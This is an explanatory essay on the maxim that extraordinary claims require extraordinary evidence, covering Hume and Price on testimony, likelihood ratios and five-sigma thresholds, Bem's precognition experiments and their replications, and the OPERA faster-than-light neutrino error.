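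Price overlooked this difference. He thought that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, the odds are 9:1 that whatever he honestly reports is true, and he applied this to a report that the one black ball had been drawn from a heap with 99 white ones. The correct odds are the prior odds of 1:99 multiplied by 9, or 1:11. Laplace, who discussed both cases in 1814, rejected Price's view as contrary to common sense.

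Price seems to have gone wrong by using one number for two different probabilities. He imagined a newspaper whose reports of uncommon events are true two times in three, and said that the odds are therefore 2:1 that its next such report is true. That is correct if two-thirds of its past reports of uncommon events turned out to be true. But this figure is already a posterior probability, and it applies only to stories about as strange as those in the record. It is different from the probability that the paper would print a given story if the story were true, or if it were false.

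He did see that the lottery example would fail if false reports were more likely to name some numbers than others, even though every number was equally likely to be drawn. He wrote that we would hesitate more if we heard that ticket number 1 had been drawn first than if we heard that it was number 1500. If some people had bet on a certain number and a man who knew of the bet told them it had won, they would doubt him, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet.

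Laplace gave the example of a lottery with 1,000 numbers and a witness who lies one time in ten. If the witness has no reason to prefer any number, a report that number 79 won is 90% likely to be true. If the witness has bet on 79, and would name it in one of every nine lies, the probability falls to 7.5%.

### Is Hume's rule a platitude?

Besides Hume's treatment of uniform experience, Earman criticizes his rule that we should believe testimony only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Earman thinks the rule is best read as comparing two probabilities given the testimony: that the event happened and that it didn't. The rule is then true, but it amounts to believing the testimony only if it makes the event more likely than not. George Campbell had already called the rule "a most certain truth" and the least significant one ever announced so solemnly. Hume's further instruction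 to subtract the weaker side from the stronger counts the same evidence twice, since the comparison already includes the evidence on both sides.

Earman also has a low opinion of the maxim. Nobody in the eighteenth-century debate denied that miracles need strong evidence. Peter Annet, who attacked belief in the resurrection in the 1740s, wrote that "a history of an extraordinary uncommon kind should have more than common proof". The defenders of miracles thought they had such proof, and Earman says that showing they were wrong takes more than "solemnly uttered platitudes".

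Millican, who defends a good deal of Hume's essay, accepts that the lottery example exposes a real fault in it. In his version, a newspaper is 99% reliable and a lottery has 1,000 tickets, so under Hume's rule the holder of ticket 718 should not believe the paper when it prints that number. But Millican reads Hume as proposing a real criterion, which compares how often testimony of that kind is false with how rare the event is. For questions with only two answers, this criterion gives the right result. Suppose a genetic condition affects one person in a million and a test for it is 99.9% accurate. Someone who tests positive then has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Most people ignore how rare the condition is and trust the test, and Millican credits Hume with spotting this error long before psychologists named it the base rate fallacy.

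Millican repairs the rule by comparing the probability of the event with the probability of a false report of that very event. Testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if the false report is less probable. The newspaper report meets this condition, because the paper would wrongly print 718 only about once in 100,000 draws, while the ticket wins once in 1,000. The genetic test result doesn't meet it. Millican admits that the repaired rule can't be used to dismiss miracles in general, because we have to work out how likely people would be to tell each particular story if it were false.

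The two therefore nearly agree. Earman doesn't believe in alien abductions either, however many people report them, because he suspects that television has shaped their stories and that the witnesses aren't reliable enough. He insists that this suspicion is an opinion about how people behave, which research would have to support. Earman is right that the maxim adds nothing to probability theory, but a truism can still be useful if people regularly ignore it, as patients and doctors do with rare diseases.

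### Is strong evidence common?

Mark Xu's short essay *Strong Evidence is Common* gives a modern version of Price's argument. Somebody once asked Xu his name, and he said "Mark Xu". He guesses that the prior odds of a given person having that name are at best 1:1,000,000, and that after hearing it the other person would have bet at 20:1 that it was on his driver's licence. If so, his two-word answer supplied a likelihood ratio of 20,000,000:1, or about 24 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Xu concludes that extraordinary evidence may be more common than people think.

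His example has the same structure as Price's lottery, with names in place of tickets. If about one person in twenty gives a false name and picks it at random from a million equally likely names, someone with a different name will say "Mark Xu" about one time in twenty million.

A reader of Xu's essay pointed out that the example would work much less well if Xu had said "Lee Kuan Yew", the name of Singapore's first prime minister. That name may be no rarer, but someone joking would choose it. The reader borrowed the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are merely unlikely and claims that are fishy. A fishy claim is one that people would often make even if it were false, like the report that ticket number 1 had won.

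Another reader, Marcello Herreshoff, argued that it is easy for evidence to make an improbable idea worth considering, but much harder for it to make the idea nearly certain. Suppose one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driver's licence. Checking a stranger's licence can then never make anyone more than 99.9% sure of the stranger's name, because a thief's licence would look the same as a real one. A third reader thought that truly extraordinary claims usually start with a probability far below one in a million, so even 24 bits of evidence would leave them improbable.

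*Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's essay with a serious point, argues that evidence tends to be strong when a question has many possible answers and the source is mostly honest, as with names and capital cities, and weak when the question is yes-or-no and the source may be lying or foolish. In its opening example, somebody asks the writer whether he is evil. His "no" hardly changes anyone's mind, because an evil person would say the same.

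Xu's arithmetic is sound, but it does little to support the claims people usually quote the maxim against. "Did you see a ghost?" is a yes-or-no question, and people say yes for many reasons besides having seen one. Xu also suggests that you might easily learn whether you are among the top 1% of stock traders, since a ratio of 200:1 would be enough. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, replied that a good year is poor evidence of this, because studies of hedge funds find that even five years of results barely predict the next.

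### How often does strong evidence mislead?

Part of the reason to trust a high likelihood ratio is that false claims rarely produce one. If a claim is false, the probability of getting evidence that favours it by *k*:1 or more is at most 1/*k*. The proof takes only a few lines. Let *S* be the set of all results that favour the claim by at least *k*:1. Each result *x* in *S* is at least *k* times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so

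$$P(x \mid \text{false}) \le \frac{1}{k}\,P(x \mid \text{true})$$

Adding this up over every result in *S* gives

$$P(S \mid \text{false}) \le \frac{1}{k}\,P(S \mid \text{true}) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

The last step holds because no probability is greater than 1. A false claim will therefore reach 100:1 at most one time in a hundred.

The bound still holds if researchers check the evidence after every observation and stop as soon as they like the answer. The same proof works when each *x* stands for a whole series of observations that ends when the ratio first reaches *k*:1. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) quotes the statistician Richard Royall as saying the chances are good that an unscrupulous researcher who keeps collecting data in the hope of supporting a false hypothesis this strongly will be "eternally frustrated".

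A coin-tossing simulation illustrates the bound. Someone tosses a fair coin up to 300 times and repeatedly compares the truth with the false claim that it lands heads three-quarters of the time. The tosses favour the false claim by 10:1 at some point in about 8% of runs, by 100:1 in about 0.8%, and by 1,000:1 in about 0.08%. Misleading results are rarer still when the sample is large and the data are examined only once. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) gives a formula by which the chance of a misleading 100:1 ratio is then at most about 0.12%, compared with the 1% that the bound allows.

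The researchers must state the claim before they see the results. Anyone can look at 300 tosses and then say that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order, which gives an enormous ratio in favour of a worthless claim. Price was careful about this, which Stigler calls unusual for the time. In one of Price's examples, a newcomer to the world watches the sun return each day and wonders whether it will keep doing so. Price leaves the first appearance out of the count, because the newcomer learned from it only that there was a sun to ask about.

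A low error rate is not enough when true claims are rare. Suppose scientists test a million claims, only one of which is true, and accept any claim whose evidence reaches 1,000:1. They could accept as many as 1,000 false claims along with the true one. To make an accepted claim more likely true than false, they would have to raise the threshold to about a million to one. Counting claims therefore leads to the maxim without anyone having to state a personal degree of belief.

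The bound also gives people a reason to doubt their prior odds. A fair coin lands heads 312 times in a row about once in 10<sup>94</sup> attempts. Someone who had put the odds of a trick coin at one to 10<sup>100</sup> would, by strict calculation, still believe the coin was fair after seeing this run. It would be more sensible to conclude that they had set the odds of a trick coin too low.

### Five sigma

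By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only when a result is at least five standard deviations (5σ) from what they would expect without a new effect. A standard deviation measures how widely results scatter by chance. If there were no new effect, the probability of getting a result at least that large, called the *p*-value, would be about 3 in 10 million.

The 5σ threshold comes from practical advice, not from a theory of evidence. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces it to a 1968 article in which the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects". Physicists at the time were checking so many graphs for signs of new particles that chance alone should have produced several 4σ results and hundreds of 3σ results a year, according to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026).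 The look-elsewhere effect is the tendency for flukes to turn up when people search in many places.

Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, gives other reasons for the high threshold. Many 3σ and 4σ results have disappeared when physicists collected more data. Experimenters may also underestimate systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated detector, which don't average out. If those errors dominate and are twice as large as reported, a 5σ result is only a 2.5σ result, and the *p*-value is about 20,000 times larger. The remaining reason is that physicists want stronger evidence for things they consider unlikely, which Lyons calls the "subconscious Bayes' factor". He quotes the maxim here and says there is sense in it.

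But a fixed threshold contradicts the maxim, because it asks for the same evidence whatever the claim. Lyons therefore proposed a different threshold for each kind of search, to start a discussion and not as a set of rules. These are some of his suggestions, with the corresponding *p*-values added:

| Search | Surprise | Look-elsewhere effect | Threshold | Chance of such a fluke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
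| Top quarks produced singly | None | None | 3σ | 1 in 740 |
| Muon magnetism differing from theory | Yes | None | 4σ | 1 in 32,000 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Unknown mass | 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | Very large | 7σ | 1 in 780 billion |
| Gravitational waves | None | Enormous | 7σ | 1 in 780 billion |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | None | Over 8σ | Under 1 in 1.6 quadrillion |

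The two ends of the table follow the maxim. The accepted theory of particles predicted single top quarks, so it would have been surprising not to find them, while neutrinos travelling faster than light would upset much of physics. But surprise alone doesn't determine the threshold. Gravitational waves would not be surprising, yet Lyons asks for 7σ because they could arrive at any time and in many forms. He also considers how important a discovery would be, which affects how much harm a false announcement would do but not whether the discovery is real.

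Even a graded scale of this kind has a problem, because a *p*-value isn't a likelihood ratio. It uses only the probability of the data if there is no new effect, and ignores how well the new claim predicts them. Lyons shows how much this can matter with two imaginary experiments that count particle events:

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| **Events expected without the new effect** | 1 | 10 |
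| **Events expected with it** | 10 | 100 |
| **Events observed** | 10 | 31 |
| ***p*-value** | 1.1 in 10 million | 0.8 in 10 million |
| **Likelihood ratio** | About 1.2 million to one for the effect | About 120 million to one against it |

Both results pass 5σ. In the shorter run, the claim predicted exactly what the experimenters saw. In the longer run, 31 events are far too many for chance but even further from the 100 that the claim predicted. A physicist who looked only at the *p*-value would announce a discovery in both cases, even though the data from the longer run count heavily against the claim. Since 31 events fit neither hypothesis, the sensible response would be to look for another explanation.

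People make the same mistake with the much weaker threshold of *p* = 0.05, common in other sciences, when they take it to mean odds of 20:1 in favour of a claim. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) discusses formulas that limit how large the likelihood ratio can be for a given *p*-value. For a broad class of rival hypotheses, one of them gives

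$$\text{likelihood ratio} \le \frac{1}{-e\,p\,\ln p}$$

At *p* = 0.05 this limit is about 2.5:1, which would barely change the view of anyone who began with serious doubts. The true ratio can be much smaller than such limits, and in one of the paper's examples it is about a thousand times smaller.

A very small *p*-value does not show that the new claim is the right explanation. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) estimates that once physicists have allowed for the look-elsewhere effect, chance stops being the main worry at around 3σ. At that point something other than chance has probably caused the result, and they have to find out whether it is new physics or an unnoticed error in the experiment.

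## Why can a large amount of data fail to convince?

A *p*-value measures how often luck alone would produce a result in an experiment that works as intended. It doesn't account for a loose cable, a participant who can see the answers or an assistant who alters the records. Such faults don't average out as the data accumulate, so a flawed experiment can keep giving the same wrong answer.

Suppose there is 1 chance in 100 that an experiment has a flaw that would produce a positive result even if the claim were false. A false claim then has a probability of at least 0.01 of producing a positive result. A true claim has a probability of at most 1, so

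$$\text{likelihood ratio} \le \frac{1}{0.01} = 100$$

This limit holds however small the *p*-value is. The table applies it to a claim with prior odds of 1:1,000,000, assuming that the claim, if true, was certain to produce the result:

| Chance of the result by luck | Likelihood ratio, ignoring the flaw | Likelihood ratio, allowing for it | Posterior odds of the claim | Probability of the flaw |
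|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 20:1 | 17:1 | 1:59,500 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000:1 | 91:1 | 1:11,000 | 91% |
| 1 in a million | A million to one | 100:1 | 1:10,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | A trillion to one | 100:1 | 1:10,000 | Over 99.9% |

The flaw keeps the odds that the claim is true at 1:10,000, even though the last result would otherwise have made the claim a million times more likely to be true than false. The data mainly show that something is wrong with the experiment.

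Repeating the experiment with the same equipment doesn't raise the limit, because the same flaw will produce the same result. Three experiments with no possible flaws in common could together reach a likelihood ratio of a million to one, since independent ratios multiply. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that affects all three would limit the combined ratio to 1,000 to one.

### Telepathy in 37,100 guesses

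In his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed experiments that the British parapsychologists Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman had published in 1954. A Mrs Stewart tried to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 attempts, compared with about 7,420 expected by chance. The difference is nearly 26 standard deviations, and Jaynes put the probability of such a score by chance at around 10<sup>-139</sup>.

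Jaynes agreed that luck could not explain the score, but he still didn't believe that Mrs Stewart was telepathic. She might have used a trick, the experimenters might have altered the records, or the procedure might have contained an error that nobody noticed. Each of these could produce 9,410 correct guesses as easily as telepathy could, so the score isn't evidence for telepathy over any of them.

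Suppose telepathy starts with a probability of one in a million, deception or error with one in a hundred, and luck with nearly all the rest. A long run of correct guesses rules out luck, but the other two explanations keep their original ratio, so telepathy is still 10,000 times less likely than deception or error. People give fraud little thought before an experiment because it is improbable, but it becomes the leading explanation once the data have ruled out luck, an effect Jaynes called the resurrection of dead hypotheses.

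The same reasoning explains how honest people can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Someone who knew Soal well might have put the probability of deception at 1 in 10,000 and that of telepathy at 1 in 100. After seeing Mrs Stewart's score, that person would think telepathy 100 times more likely than deception. More guesses from Mrs Stewart wouldn't resolve the two readers' disagreement, because it is about Soal and telepathy, not the statistics.

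The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that he would have liked to discredit telepathy, but that "the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming". *A Skeptical Eye on Psi* (Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, 2017) opens with this passage. Turing was right that chance was a very poor explanation for the results, but it was not the only alternative to telepathy.

### Unanimous witnesses

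In Jaynes's example, more data stop helping. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that more data can also make a claim less convincing, because perfect agreement may be a sign that the procedure has failed.

Their main example is a police line-up. In experiments with staged crimes, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues assume that 1 line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. They start with even odds of guilt. On these figures, and if every witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt is:

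| Witnesses | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of guilt** | 79% | 94% | 88% | 59% | 52% |

Human memory is so unreliable that ten witnesses should rarely all agree. At a fair line-up with a guilty suspect, all ten would choose him about once in 700 times, compared with about a third of the time at a biased one. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence of bias, and witnesses at a biased line-up are as likely to choose an innocent suspect as a guilty one. No number of unanimous witnesses can make it 95% certain that the suspect is guilty. Even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

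Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. In the line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above one half. Gunn and colleagues also examine a computer test for prime numbers, which cryptographers repeat until a mistake seems practically impossible. When they allow for occasional computer faults, they find that some analyses understate the test's error rate by a factor of up to 2<sup>80</sup>, or roughly a trillion trillion.

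Confidence keeps falling only if the flaw makes the test useless. If witnesses at a biased line-up were still somewhat more likely to choose a guilty suspect than an innocent one, confidence would fall at first and then slowly recover as more witnesses agreed. Enough data can make up for a flaw that only weakens an experiment.

### Nine experiments on feeling the future

The best-documented modern case began when Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments on precognition in a leading psychology journal. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) tested familiar psychological effects with the order of events reversed, so that more than 1,000 participants responded before the event that was supposed to influence them.

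In the first experiment, 100 students each saw pairs of curtains on a screen and guessed which curtain in each pair had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, the students were right in 828 of 1,560 trials (53.1%), 48 more than expected by chance. For other pictures, they were right 49.8% of the time. In the last two experiments, students took a surprise memory test on a list of words and then practised half of the list. On the test, they tended to remember more of the words they would later practise.

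Eight of the nine experiments passed the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, recalculated the results as likelihood ratios:

| Experiment | Response | Later event | *p*-value | Likelihood ratio for or against precognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess where an erotic picture is | Computer places the picture | 0.01 | 1.6:1 for |
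| 2 | Choose one of two pictures | Computer picks the target; a miss brings an unpleasant image | 0.009 | About even |
| 3 and 4 | Judge quickly whether a picture is pleasant | A pleasant or unpleasant word appears | 0.006 and 0.023 | 1.8:1 for; 1.7:1 against |
| 5 | Choose the preferred picture | One picture flashes repeatedly | 0.014 | 1.1:1 against |
| 6 (two tests) | The same | The same | 0.037 and 0.041 | 3.1:1 against; 3.5:1 against |
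| 7 | The same, with dull pictures | The same | 0.096 | 7.6:1 against |
| 8 and 9 | Recall a list of words | Practise half of the words | 0.029 and 0.002 | 2.1:1 against; 5.9:1 for |

Bem quoted the maxim and accepted that the lack of any theory of precognition justified a demand for extraordinary evidence. He conceded that, for a reader who already thought precognition unlikely, it might be more logical to believe that "some unknown flaw or artifact is hiding in the weeds" than to believe in precognition. He tried to keep the experiments and statistics as simple as possible so that fewer flaws could go unnoticed.

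That was a good answer to worries about complicated equipment, but Wagenmakers and colleagues were more worried about the choices Bem made. The first experiment included erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and only the erotic ones gave a positive result. Bem described the erotic pictures as his main hypothesis, but he had not publicly recorded that beforehand. If the negative pictures had worked instead, he might have written about those. In other experiments he tested men and women separately, or transformed the reaction times in more than one way. Years earlier he had advised students to examine their data from every angle and "go on a fishing expedition for something—anything—interesting". Wagenmakers and colleagues see nothing wrong with this kind of exploration, as long as the researcher then tests the findings on new data.

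### Three calculations from one set of data

The likelihood ratios in the table are Bayes factors. The claim that precognition exists doesn't specify how strong it is, so the probability of the data if the claim is true is an average over all possible strengths, weighted by how likely each one is. This weighting is separate from the prior odds and can greatly change the Bayes factor. If most of the weight goes to strong effects, finding a weak effect counts against the claim.

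In reply, Bem and the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson pointed out that the standard weighting used by Wagenmakers and colleagues gave more than half its weight to effects that psychologists would call large, though nobody expected precognition to have effects that large. With a weighting based on the effect sizes that psychologists usually find, they calculated a combined ratio of more than 13,000:1 in favour of precognition.

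Rouder and Morey, in *An Assessment of The Evidence For Feeling The Future*, took a position between these two. They agreed with Bem that examining the experiments one at a time conceals evidence, since all ten results were in the direction he predicted. But Bayes factors from separate experiments can't be multiplied together when each calculation starts again from the same weighting. In their demonstration, four experiments with a real effect gave a product of 11:1 *against* the effect, while the pooled data gave 54:1 for it. Rouder and Morey set aside the experiments in which the flashing pictures could plausibly have worked in either direction, and they counted Bem's failures along with his successes. They found almost no evidence of an effect for erotic or neutral material. For other emotional pictures, the evidence favored an effect by about 40:1, which would move someone who began at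 a million to one against to 25,000:1 against.

Rouder and Morey had the best method of the three, but a sceptic didn't need to know which calculation was right, because even 13,000:1 would leave someone with those prior odds at about 75:1 against. All three calculations also took the reported results at face value. Rouder and Morey called their 40:1 an upper bound because they had not corrected for exploration or for unpublished failures.

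Other psychologists showed how large that correction might be. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (Laws, 2016) describes an experiment in which Joseph Simmons and colleagues took common liberties in collecting and analysing data to "show" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm 64" made people a year and a half younger. They calculated that four such liberties together raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 61%. If Bem took as many, each of his eight successes favours his claim by at most 1.6:1, and all eight together by at most about 50:1. The real limit could be lower, because one researcher's habits affect every experiment he runs.

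For illustration, Wagenmakers and colleagues set the prior probability of precognition at 10<sup>-20</sup>. They calculated that about 2,000 participants, performing as well as those in Bem's first experiment, would give a ratio of 10<sup>24</sup>:1 in favour of precognition, enough to persuade even someone with that prior. They added that the experiment would have to be purely confirmatory and run with the utmost care. But no amount of care makes the chance of a flaw less than one in 10<sup>24</sup>. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the same 2,000 participants would raise the probability only to 10<sup>-18</sup>. Someone who started at 10<sup>-20</sup> would need ten successful experiments with completely unrelated possible flaws just to reach even odds.

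Their other argument against precognition uses evidence from outside the laboratory. If a gambler could foresee the colour at roulette as often as Bem's students foresaw erotic pictures, starting with €100 and betting €10 at a time would give them a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. Yet casinos make money, which is good evidence against a general ability to foresee the future, though not against one that works only for erotic pictures.

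### Billions to one

Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French repeated the last of Bem's experiments at three universities and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem declined their paper because it didn't publish replications. Why Evolution Is True's *Tests of the supernatural fail again* (2012) argued that this policy might have been defensible when printing was expensive, but that journals could now publish an abstract on paper and the rest online. The policy also weakens the evidence for every positive result in the journal, since readers can't tell how many failed attempts to repeat it went unpublished.

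Supporters of precognition had replications too. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. The average effect was less than half the size of Bem's original effect, but the Bayes factor was about five billion to one in favour of precognition. Taken literally, this would turn prior odds of a million to one against precognition into odds of 5,000 to one in favour.

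Tressoldi (2011), in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, reviewed six types of experiment on perception beyond the reach of the senses and asked whether the combined evidence was extraordinary enough to meet Sagan's standard. All six types beat chance by conventional statistics, but the evidence was strong for only three when measured by Bayes factors. This is a fair attempt to hold critics to a numerical standard. However, the statistics compare perception beyond the senses only with luck, and most critics attribute the results to bias, so the evidence is less persuasive than it would be if luck were the only alternative.

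One ordinary flaw can greatly inflate such a total, as a reanalysis of another large collection shows. *A Bayes factor meta-analysis of recent extrasensory perception experiments* (2013) first found odds of about six billion to one in favour of psi, the researchers' general term for telepathy, precognition and similar effects. But in some of the studies, people had chosen the random targets by hand, and those studies showed larger effects than the ones that used a computer. Excluding the studies with hand-chosen targets reduced the odds to at most 330 to one.

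Some positive combined results remain unexplained. *Stage 2 Registered Report* combines telepathy experiments from 1974 to 2020 in which participants relaxed in uniform light and noise. It finds a small effect that hasn't declined over time, and the results pass four tests for publication bias. Those tests detect particular patterns in published results, so passing them makes that bias less likely but doesn't rule out other flaws.

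The chemist George Price (not the Richard Price of the lottery example) saw this problem in 1955. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote him as saying that a thousand experiments by a hundred investigators would impress him less than "just one good experiment". By the arithmetic above, he was right if the thousand experiments might share a flaw and the good one was much less likely to have any flaw.

### An experiment that both sides designed

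The Transparent Psi Project was an attempt to run the one good experiment. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) repeated Bem's first experiment, which had produced the largest effect of any design in the 2016 collection. They first asked a panel of 29 researchers, 15 who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who didn't, to revise the plan until they agreed it was sound. Bem, who was on the panel, had criticised an earlier preregistered replication for using unsuitable pictures, and this time the panel approved the pictures before anyone saw a result.

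Each safeguard dealt with a particular kind of flaw:

- The team preregistered the study, meaning that they publicly fixed the hypothesis, the analysis and the rules for stopping before collecting any data. This prevented fishing.
- The software sent every guess straight to a public archive that kept a record of all changes, so nobody could quietly drop or edit results.
- Experimenters followed a checklist and had to submit a video of themselves running a practice session correctly.
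- Outside auditors examined the software, the data and the conduct of the sessions.
- The panel approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome in advance.

Between January 2020 and April 2022, ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 participants, about twenty times as many as Bem had. The participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 erotic trials, which is about 40 fewer correct guesses than expected by chance. Bem's hit rate would have produced about 1,160 more than chance. The data were at least 72 times as likely if participants were guessing at random than if they could do better.

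The study had a better than 95% chance of detecting a true hit rate of 51%, but it would usually have missed one of 50.2%. Kekecs and colleagues conclude that Bem's original result was probably an artefact and that this experiment is unlikely to reveal precognition even if it exists. They therefore don't claim to have disproved precognition. In a note added in 2023 to *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), Replication Index goes further and says that the failure to replicate indirectly confirms that Bem used questionable research practices. The failure does make that explanation more likely, but an honest fluke followed by selective publication would also have failed to replicate.

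*International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* lists Bem's experiments among the events that set off psychology's reforms in the 2010s. Many psychologists had reasoned as Jaynes did and concluded that if accepted methods could produce evidence for precognition, the methods were probably flawed. Those methods had also produced many findings that nobody had thought to doubt.

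### A loose cable

In September 2011, a few months after Bem's article appeared, physicists reported an even more surprising result with far better statistics. The OPERA experiment in Italy timed about 16,000 neutrinos travelling 730 kilometres through the earth from the CERN laboratory near Geneva. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The result was about 6σ, a deviation that chance alone would produce roughly once in a billion experiments.

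Most physicists suspected a mistake, and the OPERA team asked others to help find it. One possible flaw was that CERN's long pulses of particles made it hard to know when each neutrino had set out. The team repeated the measurement with very short pulses, and 20 neutrinos arrived early by almost the same amount as before. This ruled out the long pulses as the cause, but the second measurement used the same clocks and cables, so it couldn't reveal a fault in those.

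By February 2012 the team had found a badly connected optical cable that delayed OPERA's clock signal by about 73 billionths of a second, and a smaller clock error that worked in the opposite direction. A comparison with a neighbouring detector confirmed the cable fault. Particles from space sometimes pass through both detectors, and the two sets of recorded times had been out of step by about the same amount since 2008. Researchers using ICARUS, another detector in the same underground laboratory, then timed neutrinos from CERN and found that they travelled no faster than light, and OPERA's corrected result agreed.

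Different methods and rival laboratories were useful here because they didn't depend on that cable. Neither did earlier evidence from an exploding star some 168,000 light years away. Its neutrinos reached the earth in 1987, within hours of its light. At OPERA's apparent speed, they would have arrived about four years early. They had much less energy than OPERA's neutrinos, so they couldn't disprove its result, but anyone who believed that result had to explain why the speeds differed.

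### Can "there must be a flaw" be wrong?

A sceptic can say "there must be a flaw" after any experiment, however careful. Bem's critics and OPERA's both believed there was a flaw before they could identify it. Laws notes that psychologists reject precognition despite a long list of apparent replications, while accepting other effects that replicate less well. He writes that some people call this healthy scepticism and others call it resistance to evidence.

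*Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* uses Bem's case to examine whether a sceptic would need more evidence to change their mind about extrasensory perception than to keep their current belief. Anyone who gives it low prior odds would, and reasonably so. But a sceptic who believes the research has an unnamed flaw should also find that less probable when people look for the flaw and don't find it.

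Suppose that after a striking result, a sceptic puts the odds that the claim is true, rather than the experiment flawed, at 1:10,000. Auditors who would catch nine flaws out of ten then find none in the experiment. A clean audit is ten times as likely if there is no flaw, so the odds should move to 1:1,000. Four such audits, each able to catch flaws that the others would miss, would make the odds even. In practice, later audits shift the odds less, because a flaw that survives one audit is probably of a kind that auditors tend to overlook, and there may be an explanation that nobody has thought of. Even so, the sceptic should adjust the odds somewhat, because refusing to move them at all means deciding that no evidence could count.

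Kekecs and colleagues turned the suspicion into a testable claim they called the "pure bias theory". It holds that bias and poor methods account for all the positive results in parapsychology, and predicts that an experiment without them will find no effect. The Transparent Psi Project could have contradicted that prediction. Sceptics on the panel had agreed beforehand that the methods were sound, so they would have found it hard to blame the methods for a positive result.

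Kekecs and colleagues published a correction later in 2023, after a new audit by James Kennedy. The team had not tracked changes to the software in real time as planned, the server had overwritten its access logs, and the software auditor had ties to one of the laboratories. The researchers wrote that these lapses probably didn't affect the conclusions, but that some could have cast doubt on a positive result. Treating a positive result more skeptically than a null one is partly justified. An undetected intruder would have had to alter the data to create a positive result, whereas people who are guessing would score about 50% without any tampering. The lapses also broke rules that the team had set in advance, so the objections were not invented after the result was known.

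Believers can make their theory just as hard to refute. Some parapsychologists hold that believers score above chance and sceptics below it, so that the two cancel out. Kekecs and colleagues looked for such groups and found no sign of them. Bem mentions three earlier studies in which a believer and a sceptic ran the same experiment on participants from the same pool, and in two of them only the believer got a positive result. The experimenter's beliefs may affect psi, or they may affect how carefully the experiment is run. In the Transparent Psi Project, the experimenters' beliefs made no detectable difference. Rabeyron (2020), in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, argues that the results of psi research lead to a paradox and raise the question of whether the scientific method suits the subject. If it doesn't, neither failed nor successful experiments can count as evidence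 about psi.

A general suspicion of fraud can later gain specific evidence, as it did with Soal's experiments. In 1955 George Price argued that fraud could explain the best evidence for telepathy, including Soal's, and described how Soal might have cheated. He had no proof that anyone had cheated, and in 1972 he published an apology. In 1978 Betty Markwick examined the lists of random digits that Soal had used as targets for another of his star subjects, Basil Shackleton. She found that Soal had reused stretches of digits and inserted extra ones. Most of the extra digits matched Shackleton's guesses, and when she removed them, his score fell to chance.

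## Who has to prove what?

In 1955 George Price showed that Soal could have cheated, but not that he did. Whether that was enough depends on who had the burden of proof, the obligation to supply evidence for a claim. If the person making the claim doesn't meet it, others needn't accept the claim. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) describes the common idea that one side must prove its case or the other wins "by default". A criminal trial works like this because the court has to reach a verdict. Scientists don't have to reach one by a set date, so a claim that hasn't met its burden today can stay open.

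Marcello Truzzi's reading of the maxim relies on this difference. In a 1987 editorial in his journal, *Zetetic Scholar*, he wrote that "the more extraordinary a claim, the heavier is the burden of proof demanded". A claimant who doesn't meet that burden has failed to prove the claim, but this doesn't show that the claim is false.

In *Zetetic Ruminations on Skepticism and Anomalies in Science*, a longer article in the same issue, Truzzi borrowed a distinction from the philosopher W. V. Quine. To *disbelieve* a claim is to believe that it is false, while *nonbelief* is suspended judgement, believing neither the claim nor its denial. Truzzi thought that a sceptic is properly someone who doubts, and so a nonbeliever. A critic who says that a psychic cheated has made a claim and has to supply evidence for it.

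Truzzi used the name "pseudo-skeptics" for critics who deny a claim but still call themselves sceptics, and he complained that they often act as if they had no burden of proof. They find that someone in an experiment had a chance to cheat, and conclude that the person must have cheated. Truzzi agreed that a chance to cheat makes the experiment much weaker evidence, and that if the person had cheated before, we might reasonably conclude that it had happened again. Otherwise, he said, the critic should test the suspicion.

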